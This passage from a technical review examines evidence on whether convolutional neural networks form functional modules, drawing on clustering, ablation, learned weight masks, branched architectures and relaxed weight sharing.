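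Duplicated channels could produce high importance scores without any division of labour. Suppose four channels do the same work. A random group will rarely contain all four, so the remaining copies can compensate when it is ablated, but ablating a cluster that contains all four removes the function completely. This is a serious possibility for the CIFAR-10 networks because they were trained with dropout, which Lange and colleagues found creates near-copies.

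Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think duplication isn't the whole explanation. Clustering by activity should group near-copies better than clustering by weights, yet it did not reliably produce more important clusters. They also trained VGG networks without dropout or a weight penalty. These networks should contain fewer copies, and removing a typical cluster from them did about as much damage as removing a random group, or slightly more. The second comparison is unreliable because they report identical numbers for the unregularized networks under two different pairs of measures, so at least one set must be wrong.

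### Related inputs, but rarely related classes

Class coherence almost never appeared. The researchers also used feature visualization to test whether a cluster's channels respond to related features of the input. They adjusted an image's pixels step by step to maximize the sum of the absolute responses of all the cluster's units. If one image can strongly drive the whole cluster, this sum will be higher than for a random group. The table gives the range of Fisher statistics over the four kinds of clusters.

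| Network and data | Coherence for class | Coherence for input features |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, MNIST | 0.91 to 1.03 | 1.21 to 1.36 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.70 to 0.94 | 1.02 to 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 to 2.12 | 1.00 to 2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.49 to 0.70 | 1.72 to 1.90 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not given | 1.87 to 2.23 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.92 to 1.13 | not given |

Hod and colleagues conclude that clusters are reliably coherent for input features. This conclusion holds for the larger VGG networks, but none of the four results for the small convolutional network was statistically significant.

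Some of the coherence is also to be expected, because activity-based clusters consist of channels that respond together, so one image can naturally drive them all. On CIFAR-10, these clusters had effect measures of 1.33 and 1.38, or roughly twice the total response of random groups. Weight-based clusters are a better test because the method selects them without using any responses, and their effect measures were only 0.87 and 1.01. On ImageNet their values were somewhat higher, between 1.04 and 1.10. The score also adds up absolute responses from before the nonlinear function, so an image that pushes half of a cluster strongly up and the other half strongly down would count as driving all of it.

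Only the weight-based clusters of the CIFAR-10 networks showed significant class coherence. Their highest Fisher statistic was 2.12, with an effect measure of 0.407. A few clusters had an unusually wide range of losses across classes, but a cluster with an effect measure of 0.407 would have only about a quarter of the range of its random groups. In VGG-16, removing a cluster reduced accuracy more than removing a random group did, but affected the classes more evenly. A plausible explanation is that these clusters detect features, such as edges or textures, that are needed to recognize nearly every class.

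In the ski-resort experiment, by contrast, removing 20 of 512 channels almost destroyed a network's ability to recognize one class. Bau and colleagues picked those channels because they mattered to that class, while Hod and colleagues picked theirs because of how they connect or respond. Both results can be true if the channels that serve one class don't form a cluster in the graph. The range of losses is also a crude measure, since with a thousand classes it depends on only the two most extreme ones.

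Depth probably matters too. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) removed channels one after another from ten ResNet-50 networks, starting with the most class-selective. This did less damage than removing channels in random order in the early and middle parts of the network, but more in the last part. A test that pools clusters from all layers could therefore miss class-specific groups that exist only near the output.

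Neither coherence score requires anyone to say what a cluster does. Hod and colleagues deliberately left out human judgment so that the method could run automatically on many networks, and they describe it as a way to find clusters that deserve closer study. Their results therefore don't test whether people can understand the clusters.

### A network trained on faces and objects

If local wiring doesn't reliably produce separate groups, perhaps the task does. Dobs and colleagues (2022) tested this with a convolutional network trained to recognize both faces and objects. Gupta and Dobs reused the network in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (2025), which describes it as a VGG-16 trained to identify 1,714 people and 423 categories of objects. Its single output layer has one entry for each person and each category, 2,137 in all, so neither the wiring nor the labels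 marked which images were faces.

Dobs and colleagues ablated filters in the trained network and compared the damage to face and object recognition. They found that the network had separated the two tasks. *An optimized solution for face recognition* (Michalowski, 2022) reports that the early layers did general visual processing for both tasks, and the separation appeared in the later layers. This fits the ResNet-50 result, where selective channels mattered most near the output.

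The two tasks also seem to need different features. According to the summary in *A tale of two lexica*, a network trained only on faces was worse at categorizing objects than one trained on objects, and the reverse was also true. If so, sharing all the channels would mean a compromise for both tasks, which separate channels in the later layers would avoid.

The most important comparison here is with networks that the researchers trained on other pairs of tasks, either food and objects or cars and objects. These networks separated their tasks less than the face networks did, according to an abstract for a talk about the work, posted on the seminar site World Wide. If local wiring were enough to produce the separation, changing the categories should have made little difference, so this is good evidence that the degree of separation depends on what the network learns.

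Similarly, Béna and Goodman found in later experiments with recurrent networks that modules specialized only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and did so more readily when resources were scarce. Faces and objects may simply be easier to separate than cars and objects.

Training on two different tasks isn't always enough to make a network modular. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (2017) describes a network trained on two unrelated tasks in which some features contributed to both tasks in every layer, including the last ones. The paper explains the brain's separate visual pathways by combining unrelated tasks with a second pressure, to keep the wiring between neurons short. Ordinary training puts no such pressure on connections between channels.

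The experiment by Dobs and colleagues can't show that local wiring is irrelevant, since all the networks were convolutional. Local wiring might make the separation easier to learn even if the task determines how much separation occurs. Repeating the experiment with dense networks would help settle this, provided they could learn the tasks well enough for the ablations to be informative.

### Separation without a face task

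"The task" could mean the labels the network has to predict or the images it trains on. Faces differ from objects in both respects. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without category labels. Their method rewards the network for giving similar outputs to two altered versions of the same photograph, while keeping the dimensions of the output independent of each other.

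They then used a procedure from brain imaging to pick out the units in each layer that responded significantly more to faces than to other things in a separate set of pictures. They did the same for bodies, scenes and written words. To test what these units did, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the thousand ImageNet categories from the network's second-to-last layer. The correct category was among the classifier's top five guesses 61.5% of the time on average.

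Silencing the face units in all layers lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten categories it affected most. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy on the same categories by 2.4 points. The other kinds of units gave similar results, so this is a double dissociation. The researchers chose the ten categories using one set of images and measured the damage on another, so the choice didn't inflate the result. When they silenced random groups of the same size in each layer, the damage no longer varied meaningfully between categories.

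Across all thousand categories, the damage from one kind of ablation barely predicted the damage from another (average correlation 0.02).

This is much clearer evidence for functional groups than the clustering experiments provide, and it shows that at least one convolutional network contains specialized groups of units. Prince and colleagues chose the groups by what they respond to, while Hod and colleagues' method had to find groups without being given specific responses to look for.

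These groups also include units from the dense layers at the end of AlexNet. For each category, Prince and colleagues compared how strongly its images normally activated the face units with how much accuracy on that category changed when they silenced those units. The correlation was −0.61 when they silenced face units in all layers and −0.60 when they silenced only those in the first dense layer. The pattern therefore also appears when the silenced units have no local wiring of their own, although these units still receive input from convolutional layers. It remains an open question whether equally specialized groups would form in a comparable dense network.

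The groups' names were not always a good guide to what the units did. Silencing the face units reduced accuracy most for several breeds of dog and for categories such as "seat belt", whose photographs often contain people. Silencing the word units impaired recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. Activation was a better guide than the names, since categories that activated a group more strongly tended to lose more accuracy after its ablation (the average correlation between activation and change in accuracy was −0.57).

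Other experiments suggest that the training images needn't contain faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, the researchers removed every image with a face from ImageNet and trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619. A classifier that used its last convolutional layer categorized faces correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary AlexNet. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units in untrained networks, and training on images without recognizable faces made those units less selective.

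These two results concern how units respond to faces and how well a classifier can read those responses. Neither shows that removing the units damages one ability and spares another. Prince and colleagues also looked for selective units in an untrained AlexNet. In the first dense layer, 14.6% of units passed their test, compared with 35.7% after training, but the untrained units' preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures. Random weights can therefore produce units that seem to prefer faces in one set of images but do not detect faces reliably.

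### Functions that no group of channels separates

Whether ablation finds separate groups also depends on which functions the researcher compares. Faces and scenes separate well, but the content and style of a picture do not. Saha and colleagues searched for the best way to divide one image model's units into a content group and a style group, then used each group to find every picture's nearest neighbours. Neighbours found with the style group shared the picture's style only 1.1 times as often as those found with the content group. When the researchers allowed each group to consist of mixtures of units, this ratio rose to 16.1, and the corresponding ratio for content rose from 1.02 to 5.3.

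That model, Swin, is a transformer, but they found the same ordering in two convolutional networks, VGG and ConvNeXt. Searching for better groups of channels would probably not help much in such cases. In their recurrent tanh networks, searching for the best grouping of units raised the dissociation score only from 0.00 to 0.08, far below the score for a rotation.

Building separate streams into a network doesn't guarantee a double dissociation either. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained convolutional networks with parallel streams, and in most of them one stream specialized in colour and another in shape. Deleting the colour stream impaired recognition of animate things, but deleting the shape stream impaired recognition of both animate and inanimate things.

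## Evidence from learned weight masks

Silencing a channel cuts every connection through it, which in the 64-channel example means all 576 weights leading out of it. Suppose one channel responds to blue areas, and the network uses some of those weights to recognize ships and others to recognize birds. Silencing it damages both abilities, so the channel looks shared even though the two tasks use separate weights.

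Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) argue in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that units can be mere "wires" for information, while the weights do the computing. They therefore define a module as the set of weights a network needs for a chosen task. They find that set by learning a mask, which turns each weight on or off.

### Training a mask

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
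2. Choose a target task that the network can already do, usually a subset of its training data.
3. Give each weight $w_i$ an adjustable number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping the weight to $\sigma(l_i)=1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. This probability starts at 0.9.
4. For each batch of examples, draw several random masks. A mask has $b_i=1$ for a weight it keeps and $b_i=0$ for one it removes, so the network runs with $b_iw_i$ in place of $w_i$.
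5. Adjust the $l_i$ to reduce the error on the target task plus a penalty $\alpha\sum_i l_i$. The penalty lowers the probability of keeping any weight that the task doesn't need.
6. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

Step 5 needs to know how a small change in $l_i$ would affect the error, but a switch that is either on or off doesn't respond to small changes. Csordás and colleagues therefore compute a smooth value first and round it:

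$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(l_i-\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right),\qquad b_i=1\ \text{if}\ s_i>0.5,\ \text{otherwise}\ 0$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The condition $s_i>0.5$ is the same as $U_1>U_2^{\,e^{l_i}}$, which has probability $\sigma(l_i)$, as required. The network runs with the rounded value, while the training step uses the slope of the smooth one. The rounding matters because a mask that could rescale weights might change what the network computes.

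If the penalty strength, $\alpha$, is too low, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and tasks appear to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, the mask discards essential weights. The researchers chose $\alpha$ by training a mask on the full task, raising $\alpha$ until performance fell, and then lowering it.

An inverted mask removes exactly the weights that the original mask kept. If a module serves only task A, a network with the inverted mask should fail at task A but still perform task B.

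Two scores measure how far the masks for two tasks overlap. Intersection over union (IoU), which Bau and colleagues applied to image regions, here divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the number in both by the size of the smaller mask. If one mask keeps 100 weights, another keeps 400, and 80 are in both, IoU is 80/420, or 0.19, and IoMin is 80/100, or 0.8. IoMin shows that most of the smaller mask lies inside the larger, even though the low IoU makes them look nearly separate.

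### Specialization without reuse

Csordás and colleagues looked at whether networks specialize, using different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse modules, applying the same weights wherever the same function comes up.

In the test of specialization, a dense network and a recurrent one learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which to perform. In the test of reuse, networks learned to do two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each pair. The table gives the accuracy after an inverted mask removed the weights for one operation. Guessing would give 1% accuracy.

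| Network and task | Weights removed | Accuracy on that operation | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, add or multiply | addition | 13% | 69% |
| | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| Recurrent, add or multiply | addition | 2% | 6% |
| | multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Dense, two additions | first pair | 20% | 94% |
| | second pair | 21% | 92% |
| Recurrent, two additions | first pair | 2% | 100% |
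| | second pair | 2% | 99% |

The networks separated two copies of the same operation much more cleanly than two different operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on what the network has to compute. They still see some specialization for addition and multiplication, because the hidden layers shared fewer weights than the input and output layers. But the ablations support only weak specialization. Multiplication still partly worked in the dense network after the addition weights were removed, but in every other case, in both networks, removing one operation's weights also broke the other operation.

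The two-additions result also shows that a clean double dissociation does not imply that the modules have different functions. The two pairs have separate modules by that test, yet both modules perform addition.

The method can detect shared weights, so a detection failure doesn't explain the low sharing. When the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, making the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers, the masks correctly showed almost complete sharing in those layers. The researchers also trained a dense network on a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Relearning only the first layer would have been enough for each new task, but the later layers shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier tasks as long as unused weights remained.

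The proposed explanation is that to reuse one adder, a network would have to route both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, and ordinary weights can't easily move data without also transforming it.

Weight sharing avoids this routing problem across positions by applying the same weights at each one. These experiments suggest that training alone often wouldn't produce this reuse. But weight sharing doesn't enforce reuse between groups of channels, so a convolutional network could still learn the same operation twice in different channels.

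### Weights that serve one class

Csordás and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test a simple network with four convolutional layers, the same network without dropout, and the much deeper ResNet-110. They first trained a control mask on all ten classes. They then trained ten more masks, each on data with one class left out, so that weights serving only that class would tend to disappear. All ten masks used the control mask's switches for the output layer, because otherwise a mask could have removed a class simply by disconnecting its output.

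They ran every masked network on the full validation set and recorded its confusion matrix, the percentage of each class's images that the network assigns to each label. The losses below are differences from the control mask, based on averages over repeated runs.

| Network | Mean accuracy with control mask | Mean loss on the left-out class | Range over the ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, with dropout | 81% | 59 points | 47 to 67 |
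| Simple, without dropout | 78% | 38 points | 28 to 47 |
| ResNet-110 | 92% | 91 points | 83 to 96 |

When the mask's training data left out a class, ResNet-110 lost almost all its ability to recognize that class. No other class lost more than about two points on average, and some gained. This is a double dissociation for every pair of classes, meaning that either one can be impaired while the other is largely spared. Most people expect these networks to rely on shared features, and Csordás and colleagues call the result surprising.

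The size of the loss doesn't reliably rank the three networks, because ResNet-110's masks had a different penalty and learning rate. The comparison with and without dropout is fairer. It agrees with Filan and colleagues' finding that dropout makes dense networks more clusterable. But the networks without dropout still lost 38 points, so the effect doesn't depend on dropout.

The losses may have another cause. When cats are missing from the data used to train a mask, every "cat" answer is an error. Training can therefore reduce the error by removing weights that raise the "cat" score, even if those weights also help with other classes. Fixing the output layer's switches doesn't prevent this, since the mask can still remove the features that feed the cat output. The confusion matrices fit this explanation. The simple network labelled 14% of dogs as cats with the control mask and almost none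 with the mask trained without cats, and its accuracy on dogs rose by 11 points.

But a network that had only lost its cat detectors would also rarely answer "cat", so these numbers can't distinguish suppression from the loss of weights that other classes never used. Ignoring the cat output when calculating the error during mask training could separate the two, because suppressing that output would no longer reduce the error.

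Even if the weights are exclusive to one class, they are weaker evidence of modularity than weights for a reusable sub-task would be. A network that memorized a separate template for each class would pass this test perfectly without having any shared parts, such as a wheel detector for cars and trucks. A large drop in accuracy after removing the weights also doesn't mean that most of the processing is separate. A class could share 99% of its weights with the others and still become unrecognizable when the remaining 1% is removed.

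Weights used by only one task also do not have to form groups of channels. In the running example, two tasks could split the layer's 36,864 weights evenly between them while every channel took part in both tasks. A graph of the whole network could then have an n-cut near that of complete mixing, even though the tasks shared no weights. This may partly explain why Hod and colleagues' clusters of channels seldom affected particular classes.

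The mistakes suggest that the images matter more than the architecture. Leaving out "dog" made all three networks mistake dogs mostly for cats, and leaving out "truck" made them mistake trucks mostly for automobiles. They mistook airplanes for birds and ships, perhaps because of the blue backgrounds. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these relations between classes come mostly from the data. However, all three networks were convolutional, and they did not test a dense network on CIFAR-10.

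### Visual sub-tasks without their own labels

Sub-tasks that a network combines to reach its answer would be better evidence than classes. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for such sub-tasks. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images of simple shapes. In one version, three of the images contained two shapes, with one inside the other *and* touching it, while the fourth broke at least one of these conditions. The training labels did not indicate which condition the odd image had broken.

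A network could solve this task by learning one template for "inside" and "contact" combined, or by checking each condition separately. To tell the two apart, Lepori and colleagues froze the trained network and learned a mask over its weights for one condition, such as "inside". They then tested the weights the mask selected, and separately the rest of the network, on two sets of examples. In one set, the odd image broke only the "inside" rule, and in the other, it broke only the "contact" rule. If the conditions have separate modules, the "inside" weights alone should do better on the first set than on the second, and the rest of the network should do better on the second.

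They tested three pairs of conditions, with the number of shapes as the third condition, on two convolutional architectures, ResNet-50 and the wider Wide ResNet-50. They trained three networks of each architecture on each pair. In every case, the weights inside the mask did significantly better on their own condition than on the other. Removing those weights gave more mixed results. The table shows whether accuracy on the two conditions differed significantly, at the 5% level, after the weights were removed.

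| Conditions in the task | Weights removed | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | inside | no | no |
| | contact | no | yes |
| Inside and number | inside | yes | no |
| | number | yes | no |
| Contact and number | contact | yes | yes |
| | number | no | no |

Only ResNet-50 on "inside and number" has a significant result in both directions. With so few networks per task, a non-significant result may just mean there was too little data. For "contact and number", Lepori and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 had a small module for contact but handled number more diffusely. This is odd if local wiring produces modules, because both conditions pass through the same convolutional layers.

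The researchers also planned to test a vision transformer, as a comparison model that was not convolutional throughout. They dropped it because none of its settings reached the required 90% accuracy on any task; the best reached 86%. They did test BERT-Small, a small language transformer, on similar puzzles about grammar, and three of its four sub-tasks showed a significant difference after ablation. Separable sub-tasks therefore don't require convolution, but comparing grammar tasks with shape tasks can't establish whether convolution helps.

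### Finding a solution or building one

Learning a mask is a form of training, so the mask may create the module it is supposed to reveal. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), masks trained on networks with fixed random weights greatly improved performance by themselves. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that matches a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Since a mask can extract an image classifier from random weights, extracting "inside" from a trained network is weak evidence by itself that the network already had a module for it.

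Csordás and colleagues tested whether a learned mask changes how a network works by applying it to only about half of the layers. If it did, the unmasked layers would receive signals they couldn't use, and accuracy should collapse. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case, including the simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The exception was a large dense network on the two-additions task with its early layers masked. A smaller version behaved like the other networks, so the researchers suspect that the large one combined several alternative pathways, which the mask had cut in half.

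Two masks trained separately for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes had an average IoU of 93% across 100 combinations of network and class pair. This shows that the procedure is stable, but it could still be creating the same new solution each time rather than finding one the network already uses.

Lepori and colleagues repeated their whole procedure on networks with random weights. The masks again produced subnetworks that could handle one condition but not the other. For ResNet-50, trained and random networks did not differ significantly on this part of the experiment, so a subnetwork's good performance is not evidence that training created a module.

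The ablations are more informative. Removing the masked weights from a random ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to chance in both conditions. Only three of the six ablation results for the trained ResNet-50 networks, those marked "yes", differed significantly from this control, so only those three count as evidence from ResNet-50.

Even these results are somewhat optimistic because of how Lepori and colleagues chose the mask settings. They tried 24 combinations for each trained network and condition. Among those that learned the condition well enough, they kept the one that gave the largest gap between conditions on validation data after ablation. They then used the same settings for the random networks, rather than the settings that worked best for those networks. The gaps therefore reflect something closer to the most modular description of each network than a typical one.

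The overlap scores need a similar correction. In a ResNet-50 trained on "inside and number", three masks for "inside" agreed almost perfectly, with an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer. The three masks for "number" agreed much less, with an IoU between 0.13 and 0.52. Across conditions, the IoU in the convolutional layers was only 0.03 to 0.12. Lepori and colleagues take this low overlap as support for separate modules.

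However, masks this small would hardly overlap by chance either. The "inside" masks kept about 27% of the available weights and the "number" masks about 15%. Two random selections of those sizes would have an IoU of

$$\frac{0.27\times0.15}{0.27+0.15-0.27\times0.15}\approx0.11$$

The published comparison used only weights that all three masks for a condition had kept, which further lowers the overlap expected by chance. The low overlap could therefore occur even if the two sets of weights were independent, so it doesn't show that training separated them. Ablation provides better evidence here too.

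### Splitting weights without choosing the task

A mask can test only for sub-tasks that someone has already thought of, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. It also keeps or removes each weight whole, so it can't separate two functions that use the same weight. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid both restrictions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces a version that splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For example, a weight of 3 could be 5 in one component and −2 in another. The components are trained so that only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.

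*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps these goals but learns which components matter for an input instead of always selecting a fixed number. Later work applies such methods to small transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) and then to language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

The last of these points out that a network can be decomposed into functional units only if distinct parts of it do different things on different inputs. The method therefore assumes a form of the modularity at issue. Like a mask, it needs controls, such as random networks, to show that training produced the parts. To learn about local wiring, researchers would have to decompose convolutional and dense networks trained on the same images and compare how many components each needs per image at the same accuracy.

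## Experiments that change the wiring

Clustering, ablation and weight masks all describe a network whose wiring is already fixed. To find out what the wiring causes, an experimenter has to change only the wiring and see whether the division of functions within the network changes.

### One branch of each kind

In *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, Li and Deza (2021) built a network with a convolutional branch and a dense branch that exchange no information. Both branches receive a 32 by 32 image of soft-edged stripes, called a Gabor patch. A final linear layer combines their outputs to estimate the angle of the stripes and the average brightness of the image (the paper calls this "colour", but the images have only one channel). Li and Deza expected the convolutional branch to suit the angle task, which requires something like edge detection, and the dense branch to suit the brightness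 task.

After training, they silenced each branch by setting its outputs to zero. The table gives the mean squared error on the angle over ten runs.

| Branches working | Error on the angle |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.0074 |
| Convolutional only | 0.0074 |
| Dense only | 0.3367 |
| Neither | 0.3367 |

The dense branch contributed nothing measurable to the angle task, but the colour task depended on it in all ten runs. Weighting one task more heavily than the other during training did not change this. When Li and Deza trained the network on a single task, it used only one branch.

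However, the branches differ in depth and size as well as locality. The convolutional branch has two convolutions followed by two dense layers, while the dense branch has only two layers. The convolutional branch also has 265,612 parameters, 256,044 of them in its dense layers, compared with 89,020 in the dense branch. Size can't explain why the smaller branch came to handle colour, but depth might. Computing an average needs only one layer, and training may find that solution sooner in the shallower branch. Pairing a deep dense branch with a shallow convolutional one would test this. Separating the effect of locality from that of weight sharing would also require a locally connected branch.

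In another experiment, Li and Deza removed all these differences by using two identical convolutional branches, which had to report the angle and size of the stripes. They conclude that the branches still specialized, though less completely. Their averages are harder to interpret. They called whichever branch mattered more for size "conv 1". The average error on the angle was 0.0498 with conv 1 and 0.2724 with the other branch, compared with 0.0079 for the whole network. If these figures are for each branch working alone, as the wording suggests, the branch that handled size usually handled most of the angle too, so the two branches didn't divide the tasks between them. The standard deviation for conv 1 was 0.0832, larger than the average, so the five runs may have differed a lot.

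They also trained the identical branches on one task at a time, switching tasks every 1, 5, 10 or 20 passes through the data. These are the errors on the angle for two of the schedules:

| Branches working | Switch after every pass | Switch after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0065 | 0.0835 |
| Only the more important one | 0.0065 | 0.1247 |
| Only the less important one | 0.3392 | 0.2453 |
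| Neither | 0.3392 | 0.3397 |

Slower switching spread the task over both branches, so the degree of specialization changed while the wiring stayed the same. But the intact network's error was about 13 times higher with slow switching, so some of the difference in specialization may reflect poorer learning.

The branches in these experiments are completely separate up to the final layer, so the networks have a $Q$ of 0.5, the maximum under Béna and Goodman's formula. Béna and Goodman's own recurrent networks specialized clearly only when they were close to this maximum. Two halves of an ordinary convolutional layer's channels would score 0. Li and Deza's results suggest that a branch's design affects which task it takes on, but they provide no evidence that convolution creates branches.

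### Splitting the channels of a layer

A more direct change to a convolutional network is to divide its channels into groups that don't exchange information. Splitting the 64 channels of the running example into two groups of 32 halves the number of weights, from 36,864 to 18,432. The filters still cover 3 by 3 patches and share their weights across positions.

AlexNet's designers split the network this way so that they could train it on two graphics processors. The two groups of channels exchange nothing until after the second layer. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe in *Branch Specialization* how, in the first layer, one group learned mostly black-and-white stripe detectors and the other mostly detectors for broad patches of colour. The same division appeared when people retrained AlexNet, split the early layers of other architectures, or trained on photographs of scenes instead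 of ImageNet. AlexNet's later layers also have branches, but the pattern there was too subtle for the researchers to be confident it was more than noise.

They found clearer examples in InceptionV1, whose branches use filters of different sizes. One early layer has 256 channels, 32 of them in the branch with 5 by 5 filters. That branch contains all nine of the layer's detectors for black and white against colour. If the nine had landed at random, the probability of this would be

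$$\prod_{i=0}^{8}\frac{32-i}{256-i}\approx 2.5\times10^{-9}$$

In the next layer, all 30 curve-related channels are among the 96 in the 5 by 5 branch, which would happen by chance with a probability below $10^{-20}$. The researchers presumably noticed these categories after looking at the channels, so the true odds are less extreme, but no reasonable correction would make chance a good explanation.

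Filter size is a more serious alternative explanation, since large filters might be better for certain features. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features. If filter size alone determined where features form, the 5 by 5 branch should attract both curves and colour in both layers, but it doesn't. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports further examples from later layers, including some in a branch with 1 by 1 filters, so specialization doesn't seem to require large filters.

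Voss and colleagues suggest that branches specialize through a feedback loop. If one branch happens to start with slightly more colour detectors, its next layer can build colour features more easily than the other branch's can. This makes extra colour detectors more useful in the branch's first layer, so training adds more of them. In a layer without branches, a given feature is equally likely to end up in any channel.

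They also looked for the same division in layers without branches. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute weights between the first two convolutions of InceptionV1. The largest difference in how channels connected was between colour and black-and-white channels, and the next largest appeared to be frequency, meaning how fine a pattern the channel detects. This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by frequency, which happened when they trained a network with four branches in its first layer. Two branches were mostly black and white, one for high and one for medium frequencies, and two were for colour, at medium and low frequencies.

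That successful prediction is good evidence that branches bring out a tendency the network already has. But such a tendency can be much too weak to form a module. Suppose the weights between two halves of a layer are all 0.9, and those within each half are all 1.1. The decomposition would identify the two halves perfectly, because nothing else varies, yet 45% of the connection weight would still cross between them. This may be why Voss and colleagues could see a division by colour in an ordinary layer while Filan and colleagues' n-cuts remained close to those of shuffled networks.

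The evidence from branches is also mainly about what channels respond to. Voss and colleagues did not report silencing a whole branch to see which abilities the network lost. Still, the experiments change the one part of the wiring that matters for channel modularity, and the result fits the rest of the evidence. All these networks have local connections and shared weights, but the clear groups appear where the connections between channels are also cut.

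### Keeping local connections, relaxing weight sharing

The opposite experiment leaves the channels fully connected and changes how strictly the layer shares weights across positions. *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* introduces a layer that can move gradually from a convolution to a locally connected layer. It learns $K$ complete banks of filters, and each position $(i,j)$ uses its own mixture of them:

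$$F_{(i,j)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w^{(k)}_{ij}\,F^{(k)}$$

With $K$ = 1, every position uses the same bank, so the layer is a convolution, apart from a constant that can vary with position. On a 32 by 32 map, a fully independent bank at every position would require $K$ = 1,024. The connections are equally local for every $K$, so any difference between settings comes from weight sharing or the number of weights.

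The experimenters changed one layer at a time in a small network with three convolutions of 64 channels each. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs that the network had to classify by gender.

| Change to the network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.80% | 96.66% |
| First layer locally connected | 62.54% | 96.32% |
| Third layer locally connected | 71.86% | 97.31% |
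| Third layer low-rank | 82.70% | 97.73% |
| Third layer a wider convolution | 82.40% | 97.20% |

Removing weight sharing entirely from one layer lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 7 to 16 points, while relaxing it slightly with a low-rank layer raised accuracy by almost 4. Much of that gain may come from having more weights, because a wider convolution with as many weights did nearly as well. On ImageNet, a wider convolution matched or outperformed the low-rank layer. Relaxing sharing helped more on faces, probably because CelebA's photographs are aligned, with eyes and mouths in roughly the same places. Even locally connected layers, which share no weights, outperformed ordinary convolution on faces when they came late in the network.

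The losses on CIFAR-10 from giving up weight sharing are much larger than the 1.2 to 3.7 points in Neyshabur's experiments. He trained for 4,000 passes through the data rather than 150, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the training.

The low-rank layer also divided its work by position. The researchers placed each face at random inside a larger image of noise and trained a network with $K$ = 2. The network used one bank of filters mostly in the centre, where the faces overlap most, and the other towards the edges. Strict weight sharing rules out such a division. This modularity is still spatial, since every channel in each bank takes input from every channel below. The researchers measured accuracy rather than modularity, but their layer would be well suited to studying modularity, since one could train networks at several values of $K$ and run the same ablations on each.

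Weakening weight sharing complicates experiments that silence channels, because a channel no longer has to detect the same feature everywhere in the image. In a locally connected layer, a single channel might detect clouds at the top and grass at the bottom, so silencing it would remove unrelated features that share only a channel number.

Topographic networks deal with this by giving each unit its own position. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023), Lu and colleagues model the brain's visual cortex by arranging the units of each layer on a two-dimensional sheet. The connections are local, and each unit has separate weights. During training, an added penalty pushes neighbouring units towards similar weights, which restores a soft version of weight sharing. Experimenters can vary the penalty's strength. With no penalty, neighbours can detect completely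 different features. As the penalty grows, the units come closer to all detecting the same feature, as in a convolution with a single filter. In between, the preferred feature can change gradually across the sheet.

Lu and colleagues compared these networks with convolutional networks and with locally connected networks that lacked the penalty. They describe a built-in conflict between accuracy and smoothness. Recognizing objects requires many different features, but the penalty favours uniform ones, so giving smoothness more weight makes it harder for a network to become accurate.

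Clusters of similar features on the sheet are weak evidence that local wiring creates modules, because the penalty rewards that similarity. The locally connected control has the same local connections but no penalty. If clusters appear only with the penalty, local connectivity isn't enough to produce them. Units with similar weights also respond to similar inputs, but Lange and colleagues found that responding to similar inputs is a poor guide to whether units have similar effects on the output.

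### Charging for long connections

Convolution makes connections short in the image. Another group of experiments makes them short inside the network, by giving each unit a location and adding a cost for connections between distant units. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, trace the idea to Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) and several later studies, which evolved tiny networks with a cost on connections. Their own method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, uses ordinary gradient-based training:

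1. Place the units of each layer along a line, and place the layers one above another.
2. Add a penalty to the training error:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{j,k}d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}|$$

where $d_{jk}$ is the distance between the two units that weight $w_{jk}$ connects, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The constants have a similar penalty.

3. Every few hundred steps, take the most strongly connected units and let each swap places with another unit in its layer if that lowers the total cost.

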